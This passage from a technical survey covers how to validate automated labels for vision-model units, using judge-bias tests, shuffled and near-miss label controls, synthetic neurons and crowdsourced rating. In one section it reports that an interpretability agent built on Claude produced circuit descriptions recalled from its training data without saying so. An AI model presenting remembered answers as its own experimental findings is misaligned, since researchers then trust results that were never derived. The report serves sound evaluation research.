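The judges came from ten model families, so a judge from another developer can still share the first judge's errors. But some of these shared answers may be reasonable. Human raters had also answered six of the ten questions, and on four of those six at least one rater agreed with the judges. For concept labels, a person should check a few images on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they differ.

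### Details that sound plausible

GPT-4o was especially poor at noticing invented content in the chart descriptions. It received each chart, an expert's description of it and a checklist. Human annotators found invented content in 30 of the 120 descriptions, and GPT-4o flagged only two of those, a recall of 0.07. With only 30 cases, the true recall could be as high as about 0.22, which would still be low. Oamen and colleagues conclude that the judge treats plausible inventions as valid.

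The judge was strict overall. Its grades were too low on average, and it reported missing visual features in 110 descriptions, compared with 11 for the annotators. It also flagged 47 of the 55 descriptions in which the annotators had found wrong numbers. But a strict judge can still accept details that aren't in the picture, so a low average score doesn't show that it catches them.

An invention in a concept label is a detail that the unit doesn't depend on. Suppose a unit responds to all open umbrellas and the labeller writes "red umbrellas in the rain". A careful judge would say that an image of an open blue umbrella on a dry day doesn't match the label. That image activates the unit, so the label would lose recall. A judge that ignores everything but the umbrella would give the label the same score as "open umbrellas".

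Near-miss labels test how much a judge's answers depend on the details of a label. The researcher changes one detail, for example from "open umbrellas" to "closed umbrellas", and has the judge go through the same images again. For a photograph that shows only open umbrellas, the answer should change from yes to no. The score is the share of answers that change as they should. The researcher needs to know what the images show, so annotated photographs such as those in COCO are convenient.

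#### Leading questions and unreadable images

A detection question also suggests an answer, because it names the thing to look for. Oamen and colleagues asked eight models about elements that weren't in a chart, such as a benchmark line. They scored each response 1 if it rejected the premise, 0.5 if it hedged and 0 if it accepted the premise. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.88 and GPT-5.2 0.77, but Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.40 and Phi-4 Multimodal 0.04.

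Models also answered when they couldn't see the evidence. The researchers blurred one piece of text in each of 228 charts so that nobody could recover it from the context, and asked the models to read it. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases and expressed uncertainty in 8% (some responses did both). Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%, and no other model did so in more than 19%.

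These models were answering questions about charts. A yes-or-no question about a photograph may be easier, but a judge faces a similar problem when the label names something small and the photograph has been shrunk to fit a grid. To test for this, researchers can include blank images and images with the relevant area blurred, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. If the judge still says yes to "open umbrellas" on a blank image, it is relying on the label alone.

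### Order and overall preference

In some evaluations, a judge chooses between options, such as two labels for the same unit. Vu and colleagues tested whether the order of the options affects the choice. For a question with images A, B and C, they also showed the images in the orders B, C, A and C, A, B. In other tests, they removed the criterion from the question or replaced the images with white tiles.

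| Judge (%) | Accuracy, usual question | Same choice in every order | Accuracy, criterion removed | Accuracy, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6 | 20.4 | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.7 | 41.1 | 52.1 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 26.9 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 55.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 31.1 |
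| Random choice | 32.2 | 13.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The smallest judge, Gemma-4-E4B, picked the same image in every order on only a fifth of the questions. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its choice on more than a third of them. Yet for every judge, accuracy averaged over all orders differed from the usual accuracy by less than four points. Comparing only the averages would miss the problem, so the check has to compare the answers to each question across orders.

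Order effects matter less in a comparison of two labelling methods over hundreds of units if the order is randomised for each unit, because a judge's bias toward the last position then favours neither method. But the verdict on a single unit may still depend on the order. A researcher who needs that verdict can ask in every order and accept only a consistent answer, or average the probabilities that the judge gives each option across the orders. On a larger set of questions, averaging raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy by 9.7 points and took an average of 2.8 requests per question.

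Training can also help. When Vu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on questions with the options in every order, its accuracy on papers it had not trained on rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Training without the reordered copies added only two percentage points.

A detection test has no competing options, but a similar problem could arise when a pipeline sends several images in one request, because the answer for one image may depend on its neighbours. Repeating some requests with the images in reverse order would show whether it does.

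#### One opinion under several names

When Vu and colleagues replaced the criterion with the question "Which output is better overall?", the judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. With blank images, every judge's accuracy fell to about chance. The judges were therefore using the images, but the criterion made little difference to their choices.

Part of this may come from the questions themselves, because the correct answer is nearly always the source paper's own method, which could be the best both on the named criterion and overall. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger test needs questions on which two criteria favour different images. The drop in accuracy was also statistically clear for only three of the six judges. Still, a judge's score for sharpness in this benchmark isn't evidence about sharpness alone.

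Likewise, when a judge rates concept labels for accuracy, specificity and clarity, all three ratings may reflect one general impression. To test for this, a researcher can include pairs of labels in which each label is better on a different criterion. For a unit that responds to Dalmatians, "animal" is true of every exemplar but vague, while "golden retriever puppy" is specific but false. A judge that follows the criteria should rate the first higher for accuracy and the second higher for specificity.

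#### Cues outside the content

Ratings can also shift for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1, as judges of written answers. They altered the answers in seven ways, for example by adding "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" at the start, or a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. Four of the seven types of alteration left the answer itself unchanged, but the judges' scores still shifted, with large penalties for unfavourable cues.

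These shifts appear to be systematic. In three open-weight judges, the researchers found directions in the models' activations that matched the biases. Adding such a direction while the model judged an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the model judged an altered answer restored the original score. Random directions of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

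The study covers text only, but a judge that rates concept labels from 1 to 5 receives similar cues if the prompt names the method behind each label, or if one method writes longer labels than another. Researchers can leave the names out and ask all methods for labels of the same length. If the names have to stay, researchers can swap them between two labels and check that each label's rating stays the same. Detection scores are less exposed to these biases because they compare the judge's answers with real activations.

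### Shuffled captions and shuffled labels

Shuffling tests whether a score depends on the information it is supposed to measure. The captioned-patch study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried this with Gemma4-12b on a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs. The top 100 features had an average simulation score of 0.354, which fell to −0.014 after the researchers shuffled the captions among the patches of each feature's images.

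Passing this test means that the score depends on having the right caption for each patch, which rules out some simpler explanations. For instance, birds are often near the middle of a photograph, so a judge that always predicted high activations there might get a positive score without using the captions. That score would have stayed above zero after the captions were shuffled.

But passing the test doesn't show that the labels are correct or specific enough. If a feature responds only to birds' beaks, the label "bird" may predict its activations better than chance with the right captions and no better than chance with shuffled ones. The test also covered only one autoencoder, and it doesn't measure errors that Gemma makes as both labeller and judge.

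Shuffling the labels answers a different question. The researcher keeps each unit's images and gives the unit the label of another unit, chosen at random. The resulting scores show what a label can get without having anything to do with the unit. This baseline depends on how broad the labels are. If the judge says yes to a share q of both the active and the inactive images in a balanced test, precision is 0.5, recall is q, and

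F1 = q / (q + 0.5).

An unrelated label that fits a tenth of the images gets an F1 of 0.17, one that fits half gets 0.50, and one that fits nine-tenths gets 0.64. A label such as "visible teeth" fits many pictures of faces, while "parachutes" fits very few everyday photographs. An F1 of 0.6 can therefore be poor for one set of labels and good for another. Comparing the scores of real and shuffled labels is easier to interpret than comparing a score with a fixed chance level of 0.50.

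A small gap can have causes other than the judge. If many units share a label, shuffling often gives a unit the same label it had before. The many "fishing" units in Bai and colleagues' land-cover classifier would have had this effect. A researcher should count the distinct labels before attributing a small gap to the judge.

### Scores for units that training did not shape

Even when a label is correct and the judge reads it correctly, the unit may provide no evidence of what the model has learned. Two studies of language models show how large this problem can be.

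Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. For each autoencoder they sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to predict which marked words had activated the feature. In many settings, the scores for the trained and random models were similar. The gap was smaller for larger models.

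They also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so the text contained no information from which to predict the activations. Scores fell to about chance, so the judge had found real regularities in the random models rather than giving high scores to everything.

Features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few word fragments, and this changed little from layer to layer. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of fragments in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. An explanation such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate for a feature of a random model, so its high score can be correct without showing that the model learned the feature during training.

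Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which determines what direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

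- In the first, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed during training.
- In the second, they started out random and could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- In the third, the encoder weights were random and fixed, so training could change the threshold at which a feature activates but not the direction it responds to.

The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The difference was similarly small in a test of how well single features pick out known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72). The interpretability scores come from single training runs, so the gap of 0.03 is uncertain.

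Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each example. Three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43% of the features. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct its input quite well using directions that don't match the true features.

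Both studies concern language models, and vision models may behave differently. Bau and colleagues' rotation test on AlexNet suggests they do, since random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. But the test used neurons, a fixed list of concepts and pixel-level annotations, so its result may not hold for autoencoder features labelled by a vision-language model.

For a vision pipeline, the equivalent controls are to label units from a network of the same design with random weights, and to label random directions in the trained network. Labelling the random network shows how much of the score depends on training. An untrained convolutional network still responds more to some colours and edges than to others, because each filter is a weighted sum of pixel values, so labels such as "mostly blue images" could score well. Labelling random directions shows whether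 the chosen units are any easier to label than arbitrary mixtures of units. With both controls, it helps to compare the labels as well as their scores. If the trained network's labels name objects and the random network's labels name colours, training has made a difference that the average score may not show.

### When the image generator cannot draw the label

Tests on generated images don't need a judge, but they depend on the image generator in much the same way. Suppose a unit responds to empty picture frames, and the labeller correctly writes "empty picture frames". The generator has learned from pictures in which frames nearly always contain something, so it fills 30 of the 50 frames it draws. The other 20 images activate the unit more than every control photograph does, while the 30 failures activate it no more than a random photograph would. On CoSy's AUC, the label then scores

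0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

A wrong label could score higher than the right one because the generator can draw what it describes. Suppose white walls activate the unit a little because they look like the inside of an empty frame. Then 50 well-drawn images of white walls might activate it more than 80% of the control photographs do, and the label "white walls" would score 0.8.

The simplest control is to look at the generated images. For a large number of units, a vision-language model can check each image against the label, and the researcher can discard mismatches before measuring activations. The check must not use the activations, since that would keep only the images that support the label. Using a model for the check also reintroduces the biases of a judge, so a model that mistakes parachutes for umbrellas will approve a parachute generated for the label "umbrella".

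Testing labels with a second image generator also helps identify drawing errors. If a label scores 0.7 with one generator and 0.95 with another, drawing errors are a likely cause of the lower score. A label that scores badly with both may still be correct but hard to draw, so real photographs that match it are a better test. This applies especially to labels that describe relations between objects, things that are absent, or specialised images.

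### Answers from memory

A model may also know the answer from its training data. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied this in circuit analysis, which explains how a language model's components work together on a task. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that runs experiments on each component and describes its role. They then had GPT-5 judge whether the descriptions matched those in six published analyses.

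The agent seemed to do well, but Claude could describe one of the circuits without any experiments. This circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked about it, Claude listed its components by number and explained what each does. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed a mechanism close to the published one, without stating that it recalled the findings.

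The researchers warn that such recall is easy to overlook. Claude's output during the analysis never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms. The descriptions also didn't match the published findings exactly, so mistakes in an answer don't prove that the model produced it independently.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on memory or on the experimental results by mixing those results with scrambled ones. If the agent relied only on memory, its accuracy should have stayed the same however many results were scrambled. Accuracy changed little at moderate levels of noise but dropped substantially when scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. Its stability under moderate noise is ambiguous, because the agent may have remembered the answer or recognised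 the real pattern through the noise.

The agent worked with numbered components of well-known models, which made published findings easy to recall. A labeller that receives only exemplars has far fewer cues for such recall, as long as the prompt omits the model's name and the unit's number. The risk is greater for agents that run their own experiments on a named model.

With images, the model may instead have memorized which class a particular photograph belongs to, since ImageNet has been public for many years. A judge could then accept "tench" for a photograph from that class even when the angler's hand covers most of the fish, and a labeller could name the class without identifying what the exemplars share. Both would raise the agreement between labels and class names, a common measure of success.

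Vu and colleagues looked for this kind of memory by mirroring every image in their benchmark, which keeps the relative quality of the images but breaks an exact match with the published figure. The accuracy of the three judges they tested changed by −0.3 to +1.9 points, all within the margin of error, which is evidence against recall. But a model might still recognise a mirrored photograph, so a stronger test is to use new photographs, either taken after the judge's training data was collected or drawn from a private collection. If a judge does much worse on new pictures of the same kinds of object, memory may have helped it on the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

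### Controls to run before trusting a set of scores

A random sample of about 50 units is enough to reveal large biases, and the same sample works for every control that keeps the original units. Shuffled and near-miss labels are the best controls to try first because they only require repeating the judging. Random units take the most work because the researcher has to collect new exemplars and write new labels.

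| Control | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge | A model from another developer judges the same labels and images | Scores change markedly, or the judges disagree mainly on one kind of image |
| Swapped order | The judge sees the same options or batch of images in a different order | Answers change with position, even if the average score stays the same |
| Shuffled labels | Each unit gets the label of another, randomly chosen unit | Wrong labels score nearly as well as the real ones |
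| Random units | The whole pipeline runs on an untrained network, or on random directions in the trained one | Random units score about as well as the real ones |
| Near-miss labels | The researcher changes one detail so that the label no longer fits the image | The judge keeps saying yes |
| Images unlikely to be in training data | The judge sees new or private photographs of the same kinds of object | Accuracy is much lower than on well-known photographs |

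## Testing the procedure on units whose meaning is known

A detection score of 0.6 on an unfamiliar unit is hard to interpret because the labeller may have missed the concept, the judge may have misread the images, or the unit may have no single meaning. If the researcher already knows what the unit responds to, she can rule out the last explanation and compare the label with the right answer. A few dozen such units are enough to show whether a pipeline works at all, so it makes sense to try them before labelling thousands of unknown ones.

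The output units of a classifier are the easiest to use, because each one corresponds to a named class. But the labeller may reproduce class names from its training data. A unit may also depend on something other than its class; the tench unit, for example, perhaps depended on anglers. Researchers have therefore built other tests, using artificial units, labelled pictures and human annotations.

### Synthetic neurons

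To test MAIA, MIT CSAIL built 85 artificial units, which its researchers call synthetic neurons. Each is a program that takes an image and returns an activation and a marked region, as MAIA's tools do for a real unit. It works like this:

1. The researchers choose a concept, such as stripes, from the 60,000 human descriptions collected for MILAN. The concepts therefore resemble those that people have found in real networks.
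2. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text names, draws a box around each match and gives it a confidence score. Matches below a fixed threshold don't count.
3. SAM, a segmentation program, turns each box into an outline.
4. The confidence score serves as the activation, and the outline serves as the active region.
5. The 15 images with the highest activations in CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, become the exemplars.

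About half of the units respond to a single concept, such as "tail", "pizza" or "spiral". These units test whether the labeller can name what the exemplars share at the right level of detail. For example, the label "animals" would fit most pictures of tails but would be too broad.

Just over a quarter of the units respond to either of two concepts, such as stairs or fruit, and the labeller has to report both. It can miss one even if its label fits every exemplar. If the detector is more confident about fruit than about stairs, all 15 exemplars may show fruit, and only further experiments could reveal that the unit also responds to stairs.

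The remaining units respond to one concept only in the presence of another, for example to a dog only if there is a leash. They imitate units like the one that activates on grass near animals. Because the exemplars all show dogs on leashes, the labeller needs a picture of a dog without one to find out whether the leash matters. The marked region makes this harder because it covers only the dog, and MAIA's exemplars darken everything outside it, including most of the leash.

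Some of these conditions barely test whether a label is complete. One unit responds to fish in the presence of water and another to bridges in the presence of sky. Few photographs show a fish without water or a bridge without sky, so the incomplete label "fish" would predict the first unit's activations almost perfectly. An agent could still discover the condition by generating an image of a fish on a plate.

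#### What the detector can't imitate

MAIA's developers checked by hand that the two programs could outline every concept consistently. This makes the answers more reliable, but it restricts the test to simple concepts. The developers say they couldn't imitate two kinds of real unit, those that detect edges and those that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern found in both flower petals and bicycle tyres. A labeller is more likely to mislabel these than a unit that detects a simple concept such as pizza.

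The detector's responses can also differ from the meaning of the word that defines it. If the detector for "stripes" gives ploughed fields a high confidence score, a label that mentions ploughed fields describes the unit correctly but doesn't match the official answer. When both concepts of an either-or unit are present, its activation is the mean of the two confidence scores, so a clear dog beside a blurred car activates the "dog or car" unit less than the dog alone. A real polysemantic unit needn't behave this way.

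Human judges preferred MAIA's labels for these units to MILAN's. MAIA's labels also predicted activations about as well as labels written by human experts who used the same tools. But the published results combine all three types of unit. Only about a fifth of the units have a condition, so MAIA could have missed most of the conditions and still done well on average. Anyone repeating the test should report the types separately.

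### Recovering labelled face attributes

Unlike synthetic neurons, the units with known meanings that Meissen and colleagues built use a vision model's internal activations. The researchers used the face collection from their main experiments. A program rendered these faces, so its settings record which ones have beards, glasses or closed eyes. For each of 14 attributes, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of DINOv3's outputs to separate faces with the attribute from faces without it.

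The probe's weights form a direction v, and the activation for an image with embedding z is

a(z) = ⟨v, z⟩.

The unit counts as active above the cut-off that gives the best F1 on the training images. The labeller then receives exemplars and negatives, as for any other unit, but is not told the name of the attribute.

Labels written with random negatives had an average detection F1 of 85.2%, compared with 87.5% for labels written with counterfactual pairs and 88.2% for the true names. These averages cover only 14 attributes, so the small differences between them are uncertain, but the generated labels clearly scored close to the true names.

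#### Why the true names don't score 100%

A correct label can score below 1 even with an error-free judge, because the test compares the judge's answers with the unit's activity, and the probe is an imperfect detector. Suppose the beard unit is active on 100 test faces, of which 90 have beards, and inactive on another 100, of which 10 have beards. An error-free judge would apply "beard" to 90 of the active faces and 10 of the inactive ones, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.90.

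Mistakes by the judge and unclear boundaries lower the score further. Hair colour varies continuously in the rendering program, so Meissen and colleagues set the limits of "blonde", "dark" and "grey" by hand, and a judge may set different ones. The score that the true name gets is therefore a better standard for a generated label than 100%.

#### Wrong labels with good scores

The average does not show several errors in individual labels. With random negatives, the labeller called the unit for red lipstick "Dark/Black Lipstick" and the unit for dark hair "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The label for an open mouth specified shouting or screaming, which is narrower than the attribute. The labeller called the unit for headphones "Wearing a headset with microphone". That may be accurate if all the headphones in the collection have microphones, but then no image from the collection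 could show which name is right.

Meissen and colleagues explain how a wrong label can score well. Let φ be the unit's F1 against the concept it really tracks. Let c be the overlap between that concept and the one in the label, meaning the share of images with either concept that also have the other. If the unit's mistakes are unrelated to the overlap, and precision and recall are equal, the label's measured score is

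F1 ≈ c · φ.

Suppose a unit tracks beards with φ = 0.95, and 90% of people with beards have moustaches and vice versa. The wrong label "moustache" then scores about 0.86. The correct label "beard" would get the same score on a less accurate beard unit with φ = 0.86, so the score alone can't show whether a label is right. A known-answer test should therefore include pictures that separate the two concepts, such as beards without moustaches, and someone should read the labels as well as their scores.

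### Pairs of image sets with a known difference

The labelling step can be tested without a unit. Dunlap and colleagues tested their caption-based method VisDiff and several alternatives on VisDiffBench, a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets. For each pair, the method has to identify what is more often true of the first set than of the second.

For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that differ in one respect, and the researchers collected the top 100 results for each from the search engine Bing. They sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty:

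- **Easy:** dogs playing in a park and cats playing in a park.
- **Medium:** SUVs on the road and sedans on the road.
- **Hard:** people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there.

The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with altered versions of the same classes, such as sculptures, cartoons or scenes at dusk.

GPT-4 graded each answer 1 for a match with the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. On 200 answers, its grades correlated at 0.80 with the average grades of four people. The table gives the average grade of the answer CLIP ranked first and, in brackets, of the best answer among CLIP's top five.

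| How the candidate answers were written | Easy | Medium | Hard | Altered ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with vision, from the images | 0.95 (1.00) | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.57 (0.74) | 0.86 (0.92) |
| GPT-4, from BLIP-2 captions | 0.88 (0.99) | 0.75 (0.86) | 0.61 (0.80) | 0.78 (0.96) |
| LLaVA 1.5, from the images | 0.71 (0.81) | 0.39 (0.49) | 0.28 (0.43) | 0.27 (0.39) |

GPT-4 with vision did better than captions on the easy pairs and slightly worse on the hard ones. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the worse result to lost detail, since the model received 40 images in one grid. But each level had only 50 pairs, so the gap of 0.04 on hard pairs is equivalent to two correct answers. All these models date from 2023, so the scores are a historical baseline.

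The exemplars of a real unit are seldom as uniform as these sets. To imitate this, the researchers swapped images between the two sets of each hard pair. When they swapped 30% of each set, the average grade of VisDiff's top answer fell from 0.63 to 0.49. When they swapped half, the sets no longer differed and the grade fell to nearly zero. VisDiff discards differences that aren't statistically significant, so it may return no answer. Pairs without a difference are useful in any known-answer test because they show whether a labeller invents a concept when the images have nothing in common.

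The benchmark measures only whether the labeller can find and name a difference. It includes no activations, so a labeller could do well on it and still receive badly chosen exemplars in a real pipeline. Because GPT-4 wrote the sentences, every difference is one that a language model could easily put into words.

### Annotated birds and everyday scenes

In the tests so far, researchers choose a concept and construct units or images to fit it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from existing sparse autoencoder features and looks for the human annotations that match them. It uses CUB, a collection of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

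For each attribute, the simplest method picks the feature whose activity has the highest F1 against the annotation. But an autoencoder may divide a concept among several features, so the researchers also built small groups:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the images with the attribute, with precision counting more than recall.
2. Set aside the images on which this feature is active.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the remaining images with the attribute, and count the group as active whenever any of its features is active.
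4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group has three features.

A group of features that counts as active when any one of them is active suits an attribute that the autoencoder has split into cases, such as yellow heads on small birds and on large ones. It suits combinations less well. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly represented by one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A group made of these two features would also be active for striped wings and plain bellies.

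#### Checking the matches with edited pictures

A feature can match an annotation for the wrong reason. For example, one that responds to wet streets could match "umbrella". The researchers therefore used the image editor Flux2 to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pictures, it replaced one attribute with another, such as a plain breast with a spotted one. In the scenes, it removed every instance of one kind of object. The final sets contain 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs.

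The features matched to "spotted breast" should become active after the edit, and those matched to "plain breast" should become inactive. The score is

Δ(added) − Δ(removed),

where each Δ is the average change in the activity of the matched group, counted as 1 if any of its features is active and 0 otherwise. For the scenes, which have only removals, the first term is zero.

People rejected 903 of the 2,504 scene pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because the editor had left part of the object in the scene.

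#### What the matches showed

Klotz and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs with 128 to 4,096 features, trained on outputs of CLIP and DINOv2. With CLIP, the matching and editing scores were clearly lower for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, with the editing score falling to nearly zero. A common monosemanticity score barely differed between trained and untrained autoencoders.

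Their main finding is that larger autoencoders often match the annotations better but respond less reliably to the edits. On birds, the matching score of the TopK design rose until the autoencoder had 2,048 features, while its editing score peaked early and then dropped sharply. The pattern varied by design, and the JumpReLU design stayed fairly stable on birds. The researchers recommend autoencoders of moderate size. On everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated when the researchers matched groups of features, and negatively correlated when they matched single features, so a good match with annotations is weak evidence of what a feature responds to.

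The study didn't test written labels, but its method could supply known answers for such a test. A researcher could select individual features that closely match "umbrella" or "car" and become inactive when the object disappears, then check whether the pipeline returns those names. Unlike synthetic neurons, these units come from an autoencoder trained without labels. They would still be unusually clear cases, because the method can only match concepts that people have annotated. A feature without a match may respond to lighting, background or an object that nobody annotated.

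### Using the answers to improve a classifier

The experiment with dogs and misleading backgrounds, described earlier, tests MAIA's judgements by their effect on a classifier's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 83.7% when the classifier used only the 22 units that MAIA had judged to respond to a single breed, compared with 75.7% when it used 22 units chosen by a standard statistical rule.

The set-up rules out the explanation that any smaller set of units would have helped. MAIA chose from 50 units that the statistical method had already selected, and using all 50 gave 77.9% accuracy. Across 100 random choices of 22 units, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points, and MAIA's choice was more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. The random choices are also a fairer comparison than the statistical rule, because they used the same kind of final step as MAIA's units,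 whereas the rule's final step included a penalty on large weights.

The result supports the claim that MAIA's experiments can separate a breed from its background. But several conditions made the task easier than ordinary labelling:

- The prompt named the four breeds and the five environments, although it didn't say which went together.
- MAIA only had to choose between "selective" and "spurious", and the prompt told it to answer "spurious" if it was unsure.
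- Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated the data set, and MAIA made its test pictures with version 1.5, so the pictures probably resembled those the classifier had learned from.

The test doesn't show whether MAIA would have written accurate labels for these units, or whether each of the 22 judgements was right. A few wrong judgements could have little effect on the classifier's accuracy. The test also covers only one small classifier and one selection by MAIA, and a second run might have chosen different units and given a different result.

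### Units with no ready name

All these tests use concepts that somebody could name in advance, which may raise the labels' scores substantially. In Meissen and colleagues' tests with random negatives, labels for the 14 known attributes scored about 19 points higher than labels for the 512 autoencoder features from the same face collection, with the same vision model, labeller and judge.

The comparison doesn't show whether the autoencoder features lack a single meaning or have one that the labeller missed. For a face attribute, the true name provides a ceiling of 88.2%. Nobody knows the ceiling for an unnamed feature, so a score of 60% might be close to the best any label could achieve or far below it.

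The procedure can also fail on real units in ways that tests on clean ones may not reveal. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes running MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of two image classifiers. On the first attempt, MAIA returned no description for about 10 neurons in ResNet-50 and about 20 in a vision transformer. Faulty code, rather than difficult neurons, may have caused some of these failures. Whatever the cause, a pipeline's success rate should include the units for which it returned nothing.

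Researchers could make known-answer tests more realistic by building synthetic units that respond strongly to one concept and weakly to another, or by training a probe on a pattern that has no common name, such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern. For the probe, a person would sort a few hundred pictures by whether they show the pattern. The sorted pictures, rather than a word, would be the answer key, and a label would pass if a judge who reads it sorts new pictures the same way. This test would accept any wording that lets the judge sort correctly, including a long description. It still wouldn't cover patterns that people haven't noticed, which features learned without labels may respond to.

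## Measuring labels with human raters

Most units have no known correct label, and people can't tell directly what a unit detects. Researchers can instead ask people what a photograph shows and compare their answers with the unit's activation on it. Oikarinen and colleagues presented a crowdsourced test based on this idea at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their test covers the whole range of activations, because ratings of only the most strongly activating images measure only recall. They then ran a larger version, published as *Beyond Top Activations* at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The same method scored best in both versions, though nearly all the numbers changed.

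### What the raters do

Each rater sees a label and 15 photographs, and ticks the photographs in which the concept is present. If the label is unfamiliar, such as "ground beetle", the instructions recommend looking it up with an image search. A tick counts as 1 and no tick as 0. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between these answers and the unit's activations, written here as an average:

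ρ = (1/N) · Σ âᵢ ĉᵢ,

where N is the number of images in the probing set, and âᵢ and ĉᵢ are the activation and the answer for image i. Both are standardised, meaning that the researcher subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

The probing set was ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each task of 15 photographs cost six cents (five for the rater and one in fees), or 0.4 cents per answer. Three answers for every photograph would cost $600 per label, or $600,000 for the study's 1,000 labels, so the raters could judge only a sample.

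### Which photographs to show

A random sample would usually miss the concept. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so a label that fits a single class is true of one photograph in a thousand. A random sample of 180 photographs would contain no photographs of that class about 84% of the time. All the correct answers would then be "no", and the researcher couldn't calculate a correlation. If the sample contained one such photograph, the score would depend almost entirely on it.

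Importance sampling solves this by drawing the informative photographs more often and then giving each of them less weight:

ρ ≈ (1/n) · Σ âᵢ ĉᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of photographs in the sample, p(xᵢ) is the chance of drawing photograph i at random (1 in 50,000), and q(xᵢ) is the chance of drawing it under the new scheme. The sum runs over the sampled photographs. The researcher also has to estimate the average and standard deviation of the answers from the weighted sample.

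Suppose 500 of the 50,000 photographs show open umbrellas, and the researcher is testing unit 212, the invented umbrella unit. The researcher draws 90 photographs from those 500 and 90 from the rest. Each umbrella photograph was 50 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random sample of 180, so its weight is 0.02. Each of the others was about half as likely, so its weight is 1.98. The umbrella photographs then make up 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 of a total weight of 180, or 1%, which matches their share of the full collection. The researcher gets 90 umbrella photographs to test, where a random sample would have about two.

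The estimate varies least when q is proportional to |âᵢ ĉᵢ|, the size of each photograph's contribution to the correlation. Nobody knows the answers in advance, so *Beyond Top Activations* uses estimates from the image-text model SigLIP:

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x).

The second term gives every photograph some chance of selection, including those in which SigLIP fails to detect the concept. It also caps each weight at 5.

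In 2025, the researchers estimated that this sampling cut the labelling cost by a factor of about 30 for the same accuracy. In the 2026 version, the factor is about 13. The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a test on all 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 layer, with 180 photographs each, SigLIP could identify the concept almost perfectly for 1,059 neurons. For these, the sampling reduced the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. For the 217 neurons whose concepts SigLIP could barely detect, the error was 27% with either kind of sampling.

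Sampling by activation alone also did much better than random sampling, though not as well as combining activation with SigLIP. It is the obvious choice for images that SigLIP handles badly.

### Allowing for rater errors

With importance sampling, some rating mistakes greatly distort the estimate. In the example above, a photograph without an umbrella has a weight of 1.98, more than all 90 umbrella photographs combined. If a rater ticks one by mistake, the estimated share of umbrella photographs more than doubles.

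Raters often make mistakes. The researchers paid people to judge 600 photographs for each of ten ResNet-50 neurons, using concepts for which the right answers were known from ImageNet's labels. Nine people judged each photograph, and the estimated error rate was about 23%.

The researchers therefore convert the votes into a probability that the concept is present. If k of m raters tick a photograph, Bayes' rule gives

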